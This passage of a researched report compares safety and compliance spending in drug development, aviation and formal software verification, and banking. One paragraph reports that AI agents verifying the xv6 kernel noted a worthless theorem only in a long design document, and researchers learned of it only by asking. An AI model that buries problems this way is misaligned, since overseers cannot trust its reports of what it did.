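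Sertkaya and colleagues estimated trial costs by taking the cost per patient from thousands of trial contracts and multiplying it by the number of patients and trials.

In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025), Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues at the policy institute RAND compared the research spending of 268 listed companies with the number of patient-months in their trials. Each extra patient-month was associated with about $6,475 of extra research spending. At that rate, a trial that follows 1,000 patients for a year corresponds to about $78 million in research spending, including laboratory research and overheads. The researchers then applied the rate to the trials of 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019.

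The table gives the mean cost per approved drug, with medians where the studies report them. The amounts are in dollars of different years.

| Source of data | Approved drug alone | With failed drugs | With failed drugs and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey (2016) | | $1,395m | $2,558m |
| Reports to investors (2020) | | | $1,336m (median $985m) |
| Trial contracts (2024) | $173m | $516m | $879m |
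| Company spending and trial sizes (2025) | $369m (median $150m) | | $1,310m (median $708m) |

### Why the estimates range from millions to billions

To include failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divided the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it would reach the market:

cost of a stage including failures = cost for one drug ÷ chance of approval from that stage

A drug in Phase 3 has a 65.5% chance of moving on to FDA review and then an 88.3% chance of approval, or 57.8% overall. Phase 3 costs $89.3 million per drug tested, which comes to $154 million per approved drug once failures are included. The same adjustment raises the cost of preclinical work from $11.8 million to $139 million, because so few drugs at that stage are eventually approved.

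The cost of capital, which is the return that investors forgo, raises the total further. At the 11% a year that Sertkaya and colleagues used, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as nearly three. This again raises preclinical costs the most, because companies pay them first. Preclinical work makes up 6.8% of the total for the approved drug alone, 27% with failures included and 40% with the cost of capital added as well. Someone who counted preclinical testing as the safety spending could therefore report any of these shares for the same tests.

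Cost estimates also depend on whether they use the mean or the median. In the RAND study, two of the 38 drugs raised the mean from $950 million to $1.31 billion. One was a cancer drug that its maker tested for many uses at once, and the other was an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials. The median is a better guide to the cost of a typical drug, though the mean is more useful for estimating what the whole industry spends.

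Confidential data account for another part of the gap. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cost of Phases 1 to 3 at $117 million per drug, about a third of the $339 million that DiMasi and colleagues reported. In a briefing titled *The Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, Love (2016) called DiMasi and colleagues "industry consultants" and questioned how little of their data their paper shows. DiMasi's research centre, Tufts CSDD, has published a detailed reply to another group's questions, but outsiders still can't rerun the calculation.

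The higher figure could still be right for large companies, which may run more expensive trials than the smaller companies in the public data. Sertkaya and colleagues acknowledge that missing data on foreign and early trials may make their estimate too low. Their estimate is also not fully independent of DiMasi and colleagues' work. They had no direct data on preclinical costs, so they used DiMasi and colleagues' finding that these equal 44.6% of the cost of clinical trials.

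### Industry research spending by stage

Trade associations publish a simpler breakdown. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies in the United States, surveys its members every year. The table compares the survey's results for 2021, from PhRMA (2022), with its results for 2024, from *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026) by EFPIA, the industry's European association.

| Stage | Share of research spending, 2021 | Share of research spending, 2024 |
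|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Phase 1 | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Phase 2 | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Phase 3 | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| Approval | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Phase 4 | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Uncategorised | 18.2% | 30.0% |

Phase 3 was the largest identified stage in both years. The fall in Phase 4 is harder to interpret because companies left much more of their 2024 spending uncategorised. Phase 4 still fell from 16% to 11% of categorised spending.

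These figures cover one year of company spending on drugs at every stage, including many that will fail. They leave out routine quality control in factories, which PhRMA doesn't count as research spending.

### Counting safety in one drug budget

The share of drug development spending that counts as safety depends mostly on how an analyst classifies the trials. The next table applies four definitions to the budget from Sertkaya and colleagues, first for the approved drug alone and then with the cost of failed drugs included. Each row adds to the one above. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the company spends $80 million preparing to manufacture the drug, including $30 million on quality control.

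| What counts as safety | Approved drug alone | Share | With failed drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work and Phase 1 | $19m | 11% | $196m | 38% |
| Plus Phase 4 | $60m | 35% | $237m | 46% |
| Plus Phases 2 and 3 | $170m | 98% | $492m | 95% |
| Plus manufacturing quality | $200m | 79% | $522m | 88% |

The share falls in the last row because the denominator also includes the other $50 million of manufacturing work. The broadest count, 88%, is within the 50–90% range that mxschons gives for safety and quality.

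Even the first two rows are only rough measures of safety-specific work. Preclinical research also looks at whether a drug might work, and some Phase 4 trials serve marketing. But these rows leave out the blood tests and independent safety committees in Phases 2 and 3. If a fifth of the money for those two phases went to such work, the safety share for the approved drug alone would rise from 35% to 47%.

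The cost studies don't divide trials this way, and the labels in trial budgets can be misleading. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* describes a trial with more than 14,000 diabetic patients in which "monitoring" made up 23% of the nearly $250 million cost. Monitoring here usually means checking that hospitals follow the trial plan and record data correctly. This protects patients to some extent, but much of it would be necessary even if the drug were known to be harmless.

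### Why proving that a drug works costs so much

Phases 2 and 3 make up 64% of the approved drug's budget, so a lot depends on what they are for. Companies usually choose the size of a Phase 3 trial by working out how many patients they need to detect the drug's benefit. With the usual statistical standards, a trial that compares recovery rates needs about this many patients in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

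Here p₁ and p₂ are the recovery rates with and without the drug. If the drug raises recovery from 40% to 50%, the trial needs about 770 patients in total. At Sertkaya and colleagues' average of $53,180 per patient, the trial costs $41 million. If the drug raises recovery only to 45%, the trial needs about 3,060 patients and costs $163 million.

Most of the cost of such a trial goes toward testing whether the drug works. If the whole trial is counted as safety spending, the second drug's maker appears to have spent four times as much on safety as the first drug's maker, even though the second drug may be no more dangerous.

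Some of that proof arguably counts as safety. Doctors accept severe side effects from a cancer drug only if it helps patients live longer or better. A useless drug can kill patients by replacing a treatment that works, and larger trials reveal more side effects, whatever their main purpose. But a company would need some evidence of benefit even if its drug had no side effects, since doctors and insurers would want to know whether it worked.

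Spending is also a poor guide to how much a trial can reveal. The diabetes trial cost about $18,000 per patient. ALLHAT, a simpler seven-year trial, cost about $2,900 per patient. It enrolled 42,000 people, three times as many as the diabetes trial, for $120 million, half the diabetes trial's total cost.

### Monitoring for harm after approval

Trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects reliably. At the average cost per patient, $89.3 million pays for about 1,700 patients in Phase 3. If half of them take the drug, there is a 57% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, and an 8% chance for one that affects one person in 10,000. A single case rarely proves that the drug caused it.

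Companies and regulators continue to look for harm after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. They collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors and patients, search them for unusual patterns and order further studies. A regulator can then add a warning, restrict the drug's use or take it off the market.

PhRMA's members spent $13.2 billion on Phase 4 research in 2021, which was 12.9% of their research spending and 2.7% of their sales. EFPIA labels this category "Pharmacovigilance", but PhRMA defines it as any research after a drug goes on sale. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* notes that the industry's research includes trials for marketing as well as safety monitoring. The $13.2 billion therefore includes more than safety work, but it may also omit some safety spending, because companies can book the staff who process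 safety reports outside their research budgets.

Phase 4 spending also varies by type of drug. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 6% of the cost of an approved painkiller or anaesthetic and 53% of the cost of a gastrointestinal drug.

Staff figures are even less informative. EFPIA counts 119,423 research employees in Europe in 2024, or 12.6% of the industry's workforce, but does not report how many of them monitor safety.

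*Building functional and sustainable pharmacovigilance systems* cites estimates that harmful drug reactions account for 2.3–10% of hospital admissions in developed countries, and cost $30.1 billion in the United States and €79 billion in Europe. More monitoring would prevent only some of this harm, because many of the reactions are side effects doctors already know about.

### The 1938 and 1962 laws

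American law required proof of safety long before it required proof that a drug worked. In 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had dissolved the active drug in a poisonous solvent without testing whether the mixture was toxic. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Companies could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days.

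The next major change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The discovery of these injuries in 1961 led many countries to create systems for approving drugs and monitoring them afterwards, according to *Pharmacovigilance-related events, disease burden and overall efficiency of care in european countries*. In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval for a drug, show through well-controlled studies that it worked, and report its side effects.

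A safety disaster thus led to a law whose most expensive requirement concerned efficacy. Much of today's spending on Phase 2 and 3 trials goes toward meeting that requirement, but companies would run some of these trials anyway to persuade doctors, so not all of the spending is a compliance cost.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) argued that the 1962 law did more harm than good. After it passed, fewer than half as many new drugs appeared as he predicted from earlier trends. He saw little sign that the law had reduced the share of drugs that didn't work. He estimated that its net effect on consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. His argument implies that such a law can harm patients by delaying useful drugs or preventing their development, a harm that company accounts don't include.

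Critics replied that new drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because companies had already made the easier discoveries. Introductions also fell in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser, and found that research productivity fell in both but about twice as much in the United States. This suggests that the law caused only part of the decline.

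A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough. The FDA's review of drugs from 1938 to 1962 casts doubt on Peltzman's view that few of them were useless. By 1984, the agency had judged about 30% of some 3,400 products ineffective. That is good evidence that the law had benefits, but it doesn't show that they outweighed the harm from delay.

### Changes to American rules in 2025 and 2026

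In 2025, the FDA published a plan to reduce animal testing. A year later, a group of experts said the plan was already having an effect but would be hard to expand and to coordinate with other countries (RAPS, *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*). In September, the FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" (FDA, 2026). The new wording makes clear that companies can use human cells, computer models and other methods where appropriate. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence companies need.

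Drug companies and laboratory-animal organisations asked for flexibility in separate guidance on cancer drugs, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*. Campaigners have complained that the FDA was slow to implement reforms Congress passed in 2022. Species Unite's *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update* described a further bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, as close to passage in early October 2026.

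Halving the $11.8 million cost of preclinical tests for each candidate drug would save about $70 million per approved drug, because companies test about 12 candidates for each approval. Replacing animal tests would save only part of that. *Role of pharmacogenomics in drug discovery and development* cites older estimates by DiMasi and colleagues of $1.6 million per drug for animal testing and $59 million for the three phases of clinical trials.

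The FDA has also relaxed its expectations for trials. In September 2025, it said that one well-controlled trial with supporting evidence could be enough for some very rare genetic diseases. In February 2026, its leaders announced that this would become the normal standard for new drugs, instead of the traditional two trials.

If a company dropped one average Phase 3 trial as a result, it would save about $34 million. If preclinical work, Phase 1 and Phase 4 are counted as safety, the safety share of spending on an approved drug would rise from 35% to 43%, even though the company would have done no extra safety work and would have 630 fewer patients in whom to notice a side effect.

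## Software verification: measured effort in safety-critical programs

Software projects have better data on assurance effort than drug or aircraft programmes. Nearly all the cost of software is people's time, and on many projects engineers log their hours by activity, such as design, coding or testing. Aviation's software standards also treat verification as a separate process. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide written with experts from Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the FAA, points out that verification only finds and reports errors and produces no software. An hour spent running a test therefore clearly counts as assurance.

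The boundary between coding and verification is less clear when a test reveals a fault, because a manager can book the time spent fixing it as either. Hours are also a poor measure of results. Hayhurst and colleagues note that nobody has found an objective measure of software quality, since the statistical methods that work for physical parts don't work for programs. Regulators therefore look at how thoroughly a developer has checked the code.

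### DO-178C and its five levels

To get FAA approval, most developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C, which replaced the similar DO-178B in 2011. A safety assessment gives each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author must do the checking.

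| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
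| D | Minor, such as a small inconvenience | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The largest jump in objectives is between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for 12 more. A company that writes both flight controls and cabin entertainment software could therefore spend very different shares of its effort on verification for the two products.

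### Testing "A and (B or C)"

Level A's test requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, should open only if the pilot has pulled a lever (A) and the left wheels (B) or right wheels (C) are on the ground. The code contains the decision "A and (B or C)". A, B and C have eight possible combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

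| Test | Lever pulled (A) | Left wheels down (B) | Right wheels down (C) | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, and the result changes, so the lever has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ.

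Level B requires only that the decision comes out both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. But they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the right wheels and written "A and B", a mistake that test 4 would expose.

MC/DC can still miss errors. If the code opened the reversers only when exactly one set of wheels was on the ground, all four tests would pass, yet the reversers would stay shut when both sets were. Engineers would probably catch this error because the standard calls for tests based on the requirements, and a landing on all wheels is an obvious case. They measure coverage afterwards to find code that those tests never exercised, because that code may do something nobody asked for.

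### What the highest level adds to the cost

Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports that many developers in an industry survey considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant, though this is their opinion rather than a measured cost.

Data from real aircraft software suggest that level A requires modestly more tests than level B. Hayhurst and colleagues report the number of conditions in each of 20,256 logical expressions from five level A systems in 1995. About 81% of the expressions had only one condition, and these need no more tests at level A than at level B. The minimum number of tests for each expression adds up to about 40,500 at level B and between 48,000 and 49,300 at level A, an increase of about a fifth.

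The increase in cost could be larger or smaller. One test run can exercise many expressions at once, but tests for complicated expressions take longer to design. Level A developers must also do extra checks if the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, adds code they can't trace to the original.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) takes far fewer tests than checking every combination of inputs. For an expression with 36 inputs, testing every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. NASA calls for full MC/DC for its own safety-critical code and lists similar standards for cars and nuclear equipment.

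The best-known rule of thumb for verification as a whole comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he recommended setting aside half of a project's schedule for testing. His figure is a share of calendar time, so it can't be compared directly with a share of staff hours, and he wasn't writing specifically about safety-critical software.

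### The Space Shuttle's flight software

*They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 magazine article by Charles Fishman, describes the work of about 260 people at Lockheed Martin who looked after the 420,000 lines of code that flew the Space Shuttle. The latest three versions had one known error each, and the latest 11 had 17 errors in total. Fishman estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have 5,000.

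The team cost about $35 million a year, or $83 per line of code. If the budget had been the same for 15 years, the total would have been $1,250 per line. These figures include more than safety spending, because the money paid for writing and changing the code as well as checking it.

Coders and verifiers worked in separate groups under different managers. According to Fishman, the team found 85% of its errors before formal testing began. Much of the assurance must therefore have come from earlier work such as code reviews.

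### NASA's independent verification programme

NASA also has a separate organisation that checks its most critical software. It opened in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, after reviews following the Challenger accident called for checks by people outside the project. The programme has recently received roughly $40 million a year, about 0.2% of NASA's budget of more than $20 billion.

That percentage is low partly because most of NASA's budget has nothing to do with software. Suppose a $1 billion spacecraft includes $80 million of software, and independent checks of that software cost $6 million. The checks equal 0.6% of the spacecraft's total cost but 7.5% of the software's cost. NASA pays for most of this work centrally, so the project's own accounts might show no spending on it.

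### Proving a kernel correct

Tests cover only some of the situations a program could encounter. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical specification of what the program should do, then prove that the code satisfies it in every case the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. The team's 2009 paper reports that the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

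| What counts as proof effort | Proof | Design and code | Proof's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 person-years | 2.2 person-years | 90% |
| Work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years | 2.2 person-years | 83% |
| The team's estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 person-years | 2 person-years | 75% |

Comparing seL4 with a conventional kernel gives a lower estimate of proof's share of the cost. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a blog post by a member of the seL4 team, puts the cost of seL4 at under $400 per line without the reusable tools. An earlier kernel from a similar university group cost a half to a third as much, which implies that proof accounted for half to two-thirds of seL4's cost. This share is probably lower partly because the conventional kernel's cost included its own testing and debugging, some of which proof makes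 unnecessary.

Formal proof may even have been cheap for the assurance it gave. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for a high level of security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million and provided less assurance than the proof. The comparison is rough, however, because it sets the project's recorded costs against a rule of thumb.

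People often misquote the seL4 figures. The usual summary is 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, which microkerneldude (2025) calls "quite incorrect" in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification*. Trustworthy Systems gives a total of 25 person-years, including design and documentation. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list suspected that this number was the source of an article's claim that such a system costs 25 times as much as one with no testing or verification. The contributor recommended *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by the seL4 team (Klein, Andronick and colleagues), as the authoritative source.

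### Proofs written by AI

AI has since made proofs much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude AI models proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company.

The team started from existing tests that feed many unusual inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expected results into mathematical statements and proved that the compiled programs would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 such tests and any input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Because the proofs apply to the compiled code, a compiler mistake can't invalidate them.

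The project took a few weeks, but it proved less about each library than the seL4 team proved about its kernel. The proofs rule out crashes but not wrong answers, and they apply to a simplified model of a computer that runs one task at a time.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provide a closer comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including building their proof framework. Even if both had worked every day, that would be less than 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 for the seL4 proof. This figure excludes the cost of running the agents, and the two proofs cover different properties. For example, the xv6 proof doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another.

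Verification exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. Later changes also took little effort to verify. Even a small edit can alter the whole compiled kernel, but an agent could repair all the affected proofs within several hours.

Now that AI agents can write proofs, the length of a proof is a poor guide to the effort behind it. People verified the CompCert compiler before such tools existed, and its proofs are eight times as long as its code (Dafny, 2025, *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*). Agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof for xv6, or 190 for each line of the kernel. The total for Anthropic's project is 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

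In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proved that the translations were correct. People spent about two days on the six hardest, not counting the work of building the system that the models used. Theorem estimates that the whole task would otherwise have taken 2.5 person-years for verification and another three months for translation.

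### What people still have to check

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the engineers chose the right thing to prove. Late in the xv6 project, an agent's notes showed that a theorem about recovery from power failures was worthless. The theorem was meant to show that files survived on the computer's disk, but it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. The researchers then fixed the theorem.

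To understand exactly what the main xv6 theorem guarantees, a reader needs about 4,600 lines of definitions and a standard processor model of more than 21,000 lines. The definitions alone are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs take less effort, specifying and modelling the system becomes the bottleneck. Both work for a verification company, but the xv6 project supports their argument, because its slowest work was revising specifications that turned out to be too weak.

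### How cheaper assurance changes the share

When assurance gets cheaper, a company can buy more of it with a smaller share of its budget. For example, if a software project spends $5 million on development and $5 million on verification, and verification becomes ten times cheaper, the project could do twice as much verification for $1 million. Verification's share of the budget would fall from a half to a sixth.

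| Case | Development | Verification | Amount of verification | Verification's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $5m | $5m | Original amount | 50% |
| Company buys the same amount | $5m | $0.5m | Original amount | 9% |
| Company buys three times as much | $5m | $1.5m | Three times as much | 23% |
| Development also becomes ten times cheaper | $0.5m | $0.5m | Original amount | 50% |

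In the third row, the company does three times as much verification, but the share spent on it falls by more than half. In the last row, the share is the same as before because AI has made writing the code cheaper too.

Cheaper assurance can also lead a company to spend more. At the fuel depot, the most expensive precautions weren't worth buying, but cheaper ones justified spending millions. Formal proof was likewise too expensive to be worthwhile for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects lower costs to make it worthwhile for much more software, and AI-written code to increase the need for it. Companies that never paid for proofs may therefore start to, while those that already did may spend less.

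## Surveys and job records: bank compliance after 2008 and compliance labour across industries

After the 2008 financial crisis, new rules gave banks far more to check, and most of the work needed people. M&T, an American regional bank, estimated that its yearly compliance cost rose from $90 million in 2010 to $440 million in 2016, or nearly 15% of its operating expenses. The figures come from a shareholder letter quoted in the Bank Policy Institute's *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024).

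JPMorgan Chase told shareholders that it would add 13,000 employees to regulatory, compliance and control work between the start of 2012 and the end of 2014. It employed roughly 250,000 people at the time, so the additions alone equalled about 5% of its staff. As in other industries, compliance cost differs from safety spending, and many bank rules aim to protect customers or catch criminals rather than to keep the bank from failing.

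### What the new rules required

The main American law was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which applies stricter rules to larger banks. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, set up a risk committee with independent directors and report to a new consumer protection agency (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022, *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*). The act also capped the fees they could charge shops for debit-card payments. Banks with more than $50 billion had to meet further capital and liquidity requirements, run more stress tests and submit yearly resolution plans.

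Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Holding more capital takes no extra staff, but working out how much to hold requires people to estimate the risk of each kind of loan. In a stress test, a bank estimates what it would lose in a severe recession. Some employees collect the loan data, others build the models, and a separate team checks the models. A resolution plan explains how the bank could be wound up without spreading the damage, so lawyers and accountants have to trace what each subsidiary owes the others.

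Money-laundering rules predate the 2008 crisis, but breaking them became much more expensive after it. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.921 billion in settlements with American authorities and to strengthen its compliance, according to Private Banker International. Banks have to identify their customers, screen payments and investigate suspicious ones. BCG's *Risky Times Call for Innovation in Bank Compliance*, a consultancy's comparison of banks on five continents, reports that 90% or more of the alerts from monitoring software can be false. Much of the review is still manual.

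### What banks say they spend

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members at the end of 2023, most of which have more than $100 billion in assets. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, asks community banks every year how much of their spending goes to compliance. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used ten years of their answers to compare the smallest quarter of the banks with the largest.

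| Source | What it counts | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&T, 2016 | The bank's own estimate of all compliance costs | Operating expenses | Nearly 15% |
| Bank Policy Institute, 2023 | Staff in compliance functions | Workforce | 5% |
| Bank Policy Institute, 2023 | IT spending on compliance and examiners' demands | IT budget | 13% |
| BCG | Central compliance department | Total costs | 1.1–1.7% (medians) |
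| BCG | Compliance staff at the most important global banks | Workforce | 2.9% |
| Siems, 2015–24 | Staff costs due to compliance, smallest community banks | Staff costs | 11–15.5% |
| Siems, 2015–24 | Staff costs due to compliance, largest community banks | Staff costs | 5.6–9.6% |

Much of the gap between M&T's and BCG's figures probably comes from which costs each counts as compliance. Banks divide their controls into three "lines of defence": the business units, the compliance department and the auditors. BCG counts only the second line, because staff in the first do compliance alongside other work and banks rarely record the cost separately. The choice of denominator also changes the ratio. Dodd Frank Update's *Compliance costs make up 22 percent of community bank net income* (2015) reported that compliance came to 11% of personnel expenses but 22% of net income in the 2015 survey of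 community banks.

A Bank Policy Institute survey found that senior executives spent 42% of their time on compliance or examiners' demands, 75% more than in 2016, which implies an earlier share of 24%. The survey asked about 2016 seven years later, so the comparison depends on old records or memory. The institute also has an obvious interest in high figures, and in October 2024 it cited these results in a letter urging regulators to cut back.

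Regulators' estimates can also be wrong. In the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024), banks said each suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours, while the Treasury's financial crimes agency had estimated 1.98. The two figures may cover different steps, but a tenfold gap for a single form is a reason to distrust any total built from such estimates.

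CSBS doesn't represent banks, though it argues for lighter rules for small ones. The main problem with its survey is that only 9–12% of banks answered the compliance question each year. Bankers who resent regulation may be more likely to reply, which would push the shares up. Siems and Ross also acknowledge in *Too Small to Scale* that bankers may classify the same cost differently, as "compliance" or "operations".

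These problems affect the level of reported compliance costs more than the gap between small and large banks, which appeared in staff costs in all ten years. The gap was widest for consulting costs, of which the smallest banks attributed 50–64% to compliance and the largest 19–30%. Exaggeration could explain the gap only if small banks exaggerated more than large ones year after year.

### Measuring compliance from job descriptions

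Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, started with a government database of 19,636 tasks that people do in different occupations, rather than asking firms about compliance. They searched it by keyword, read the matches, and identified 829 tasks related to regulation, such as inspecting a building site for compliance with safety codes. They gave each of these a weight of up to 1, with lower weights for tasks only loosely tied to regulation.

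Averaging over all the tasks in an occupation, by importance, gives the regulatory share of that job. It is 34.3% for compliance officers and 20.4% for lawyers. The researchers then applied these shares to a federal survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014:

compliance share = sum of (regulatory share of each job × total pay for that job) ÷ total wage bill

Suppose a bank pays $500,000 to compliance officers, $300,000 to lawyers and $9.2 million to staff with no regulatory tasks. Its compliance labour costs $171,500 for the officers plus $61,200 for the lawyers, or 2.3% of the wage bill. Counting only dedicated staff would give 5%, because it would include the compliance officers' whole salaries and leave out the lawyers.

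The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under the strict definition and 3.33% under a broad one that includes taxes. The national total in 2014 was $79 billion under the main definition and $239 billion under the broad one, which also covered firms that sell legal and compliance services. Adding equipment raised the broad total to $289 billion. A separate study by Joseph Kalmenovitz, described in the Kenan Institute's *Up to Code*, estimated that federal paperwork took up 3.2% of working hours in an average year between 1980 and 2020.

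The job-based measure moves in the same direction as the strictness of the rules. Compliance labour in oil and gas extraction fell by about half a percentage point, relative to related industries, after a 2005 law exempted producers from some environmental rules. It rose by slightly more after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill led to new rules in 2010. A count of restrictive words in federal regulations, similar to the one the American Action Forum used for nuclear power, went up after the 2005 law, even though the law loosened the rules.

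### Banks compared with other hazardous industries

The next table gives the strict measure for the average workplace in several industries.

| Industry | Compliance share of wage bill |
|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturing | 3.3% |
| Oil refining and coal products | 3.0% |
| Utilities | 2.7% |
| Oil and gas extraction | 2.7% |
| Transport equipment, including aircraft | 2.5% |
| Banks and other lenders | 2.4% |
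| Mining, except oil and gas | 2.2% |
| All industries | 1.3% |

Banks are near the bottom of this group. The measured gap between them and chemical plants is probably too small, because the measure leaves out structures such as reinforced concrete walls, which matter at a refinery but hardly at all in a bank. In surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues, labour made up 94% of compliance costs in finance and 68% in manufacturing.

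This method is a poor guide to safety work, though. Bus and taxi companies have the highest share of any industry, at 3.9%. Airlines aren't among the top 25 industries, so their share must be below 2.1%, lower than plastics factories' share. An aircraft mechanic's repairs count only if the task description mentions regulation. The method also assumes that an engineer at a refinery spends the same share of time on rules as one at a toy factory.

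### Banks that stay just below a threshold

Alvero and colleagues instead looked for banks avoiding the Dodd-Frank rules that begin at $10 billion in assets. If complying costs enough, some banks will stay just below that threshold. Before Dodd-Frank, there were 109 banks with $10–11 billion in assets for every 100 with $9–10 billion. Afterwards there were 42. There was no similar drop at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began.

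Staying small costs a bank some profit. Let T be the threshold and A the assets that the bank would otherwise choose. In the researchers' model, the share of profit it gives up by shrinking to T is

1 − (T ÷ A) × [1 + ln(A ÷ T)]

A bank that would otherwise have $11 billion in assets loses only about 0.4% of its profit by shrinking to $10 billion, because the last loans it makes earn very little. If such a bank is indifferent between shrinking and complying with the rules, complying must also cost it about 0.4% of its profit.

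The researchers estimated the cost from the full distribution of bank sizes between 2010 and 2018. Crossing $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41% of its average yearly profit, and crossing $50 billion cost another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion, the total was $4.16 million a year, enough to hire 52 compliance officers. When Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half, and the estimated cost at $50 billion almost disappeared.

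Survey estimates of Dodd-Frank's cost had been much higher, from 1.8% of profits (the American Action Forum) to 9.9% (*Bank Director* magazine). If crossing $10 billion in assets cost 9.9% of profits, the formula implies that even banks that wanted $17 billion would have shrunk to stay below that threshold, but the bunching occurred over a much narrower range.

This is good evidence that the threshold rules were cheap for banks near the thresholds, but weak evidence about the cost of compliance as a whole. M&T was more than twice the size of the $50 billion bank and reported an increase of $350 million a year, over 80 times the estimate of $4.16 million. M&T may have exaggerated some of its figure, but the method also misses the cost of rules that apply to banks of every size, including those on money laundering. It also counts costs other than compliance work, such as the income banks lost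 when the act capped debit-card fees.

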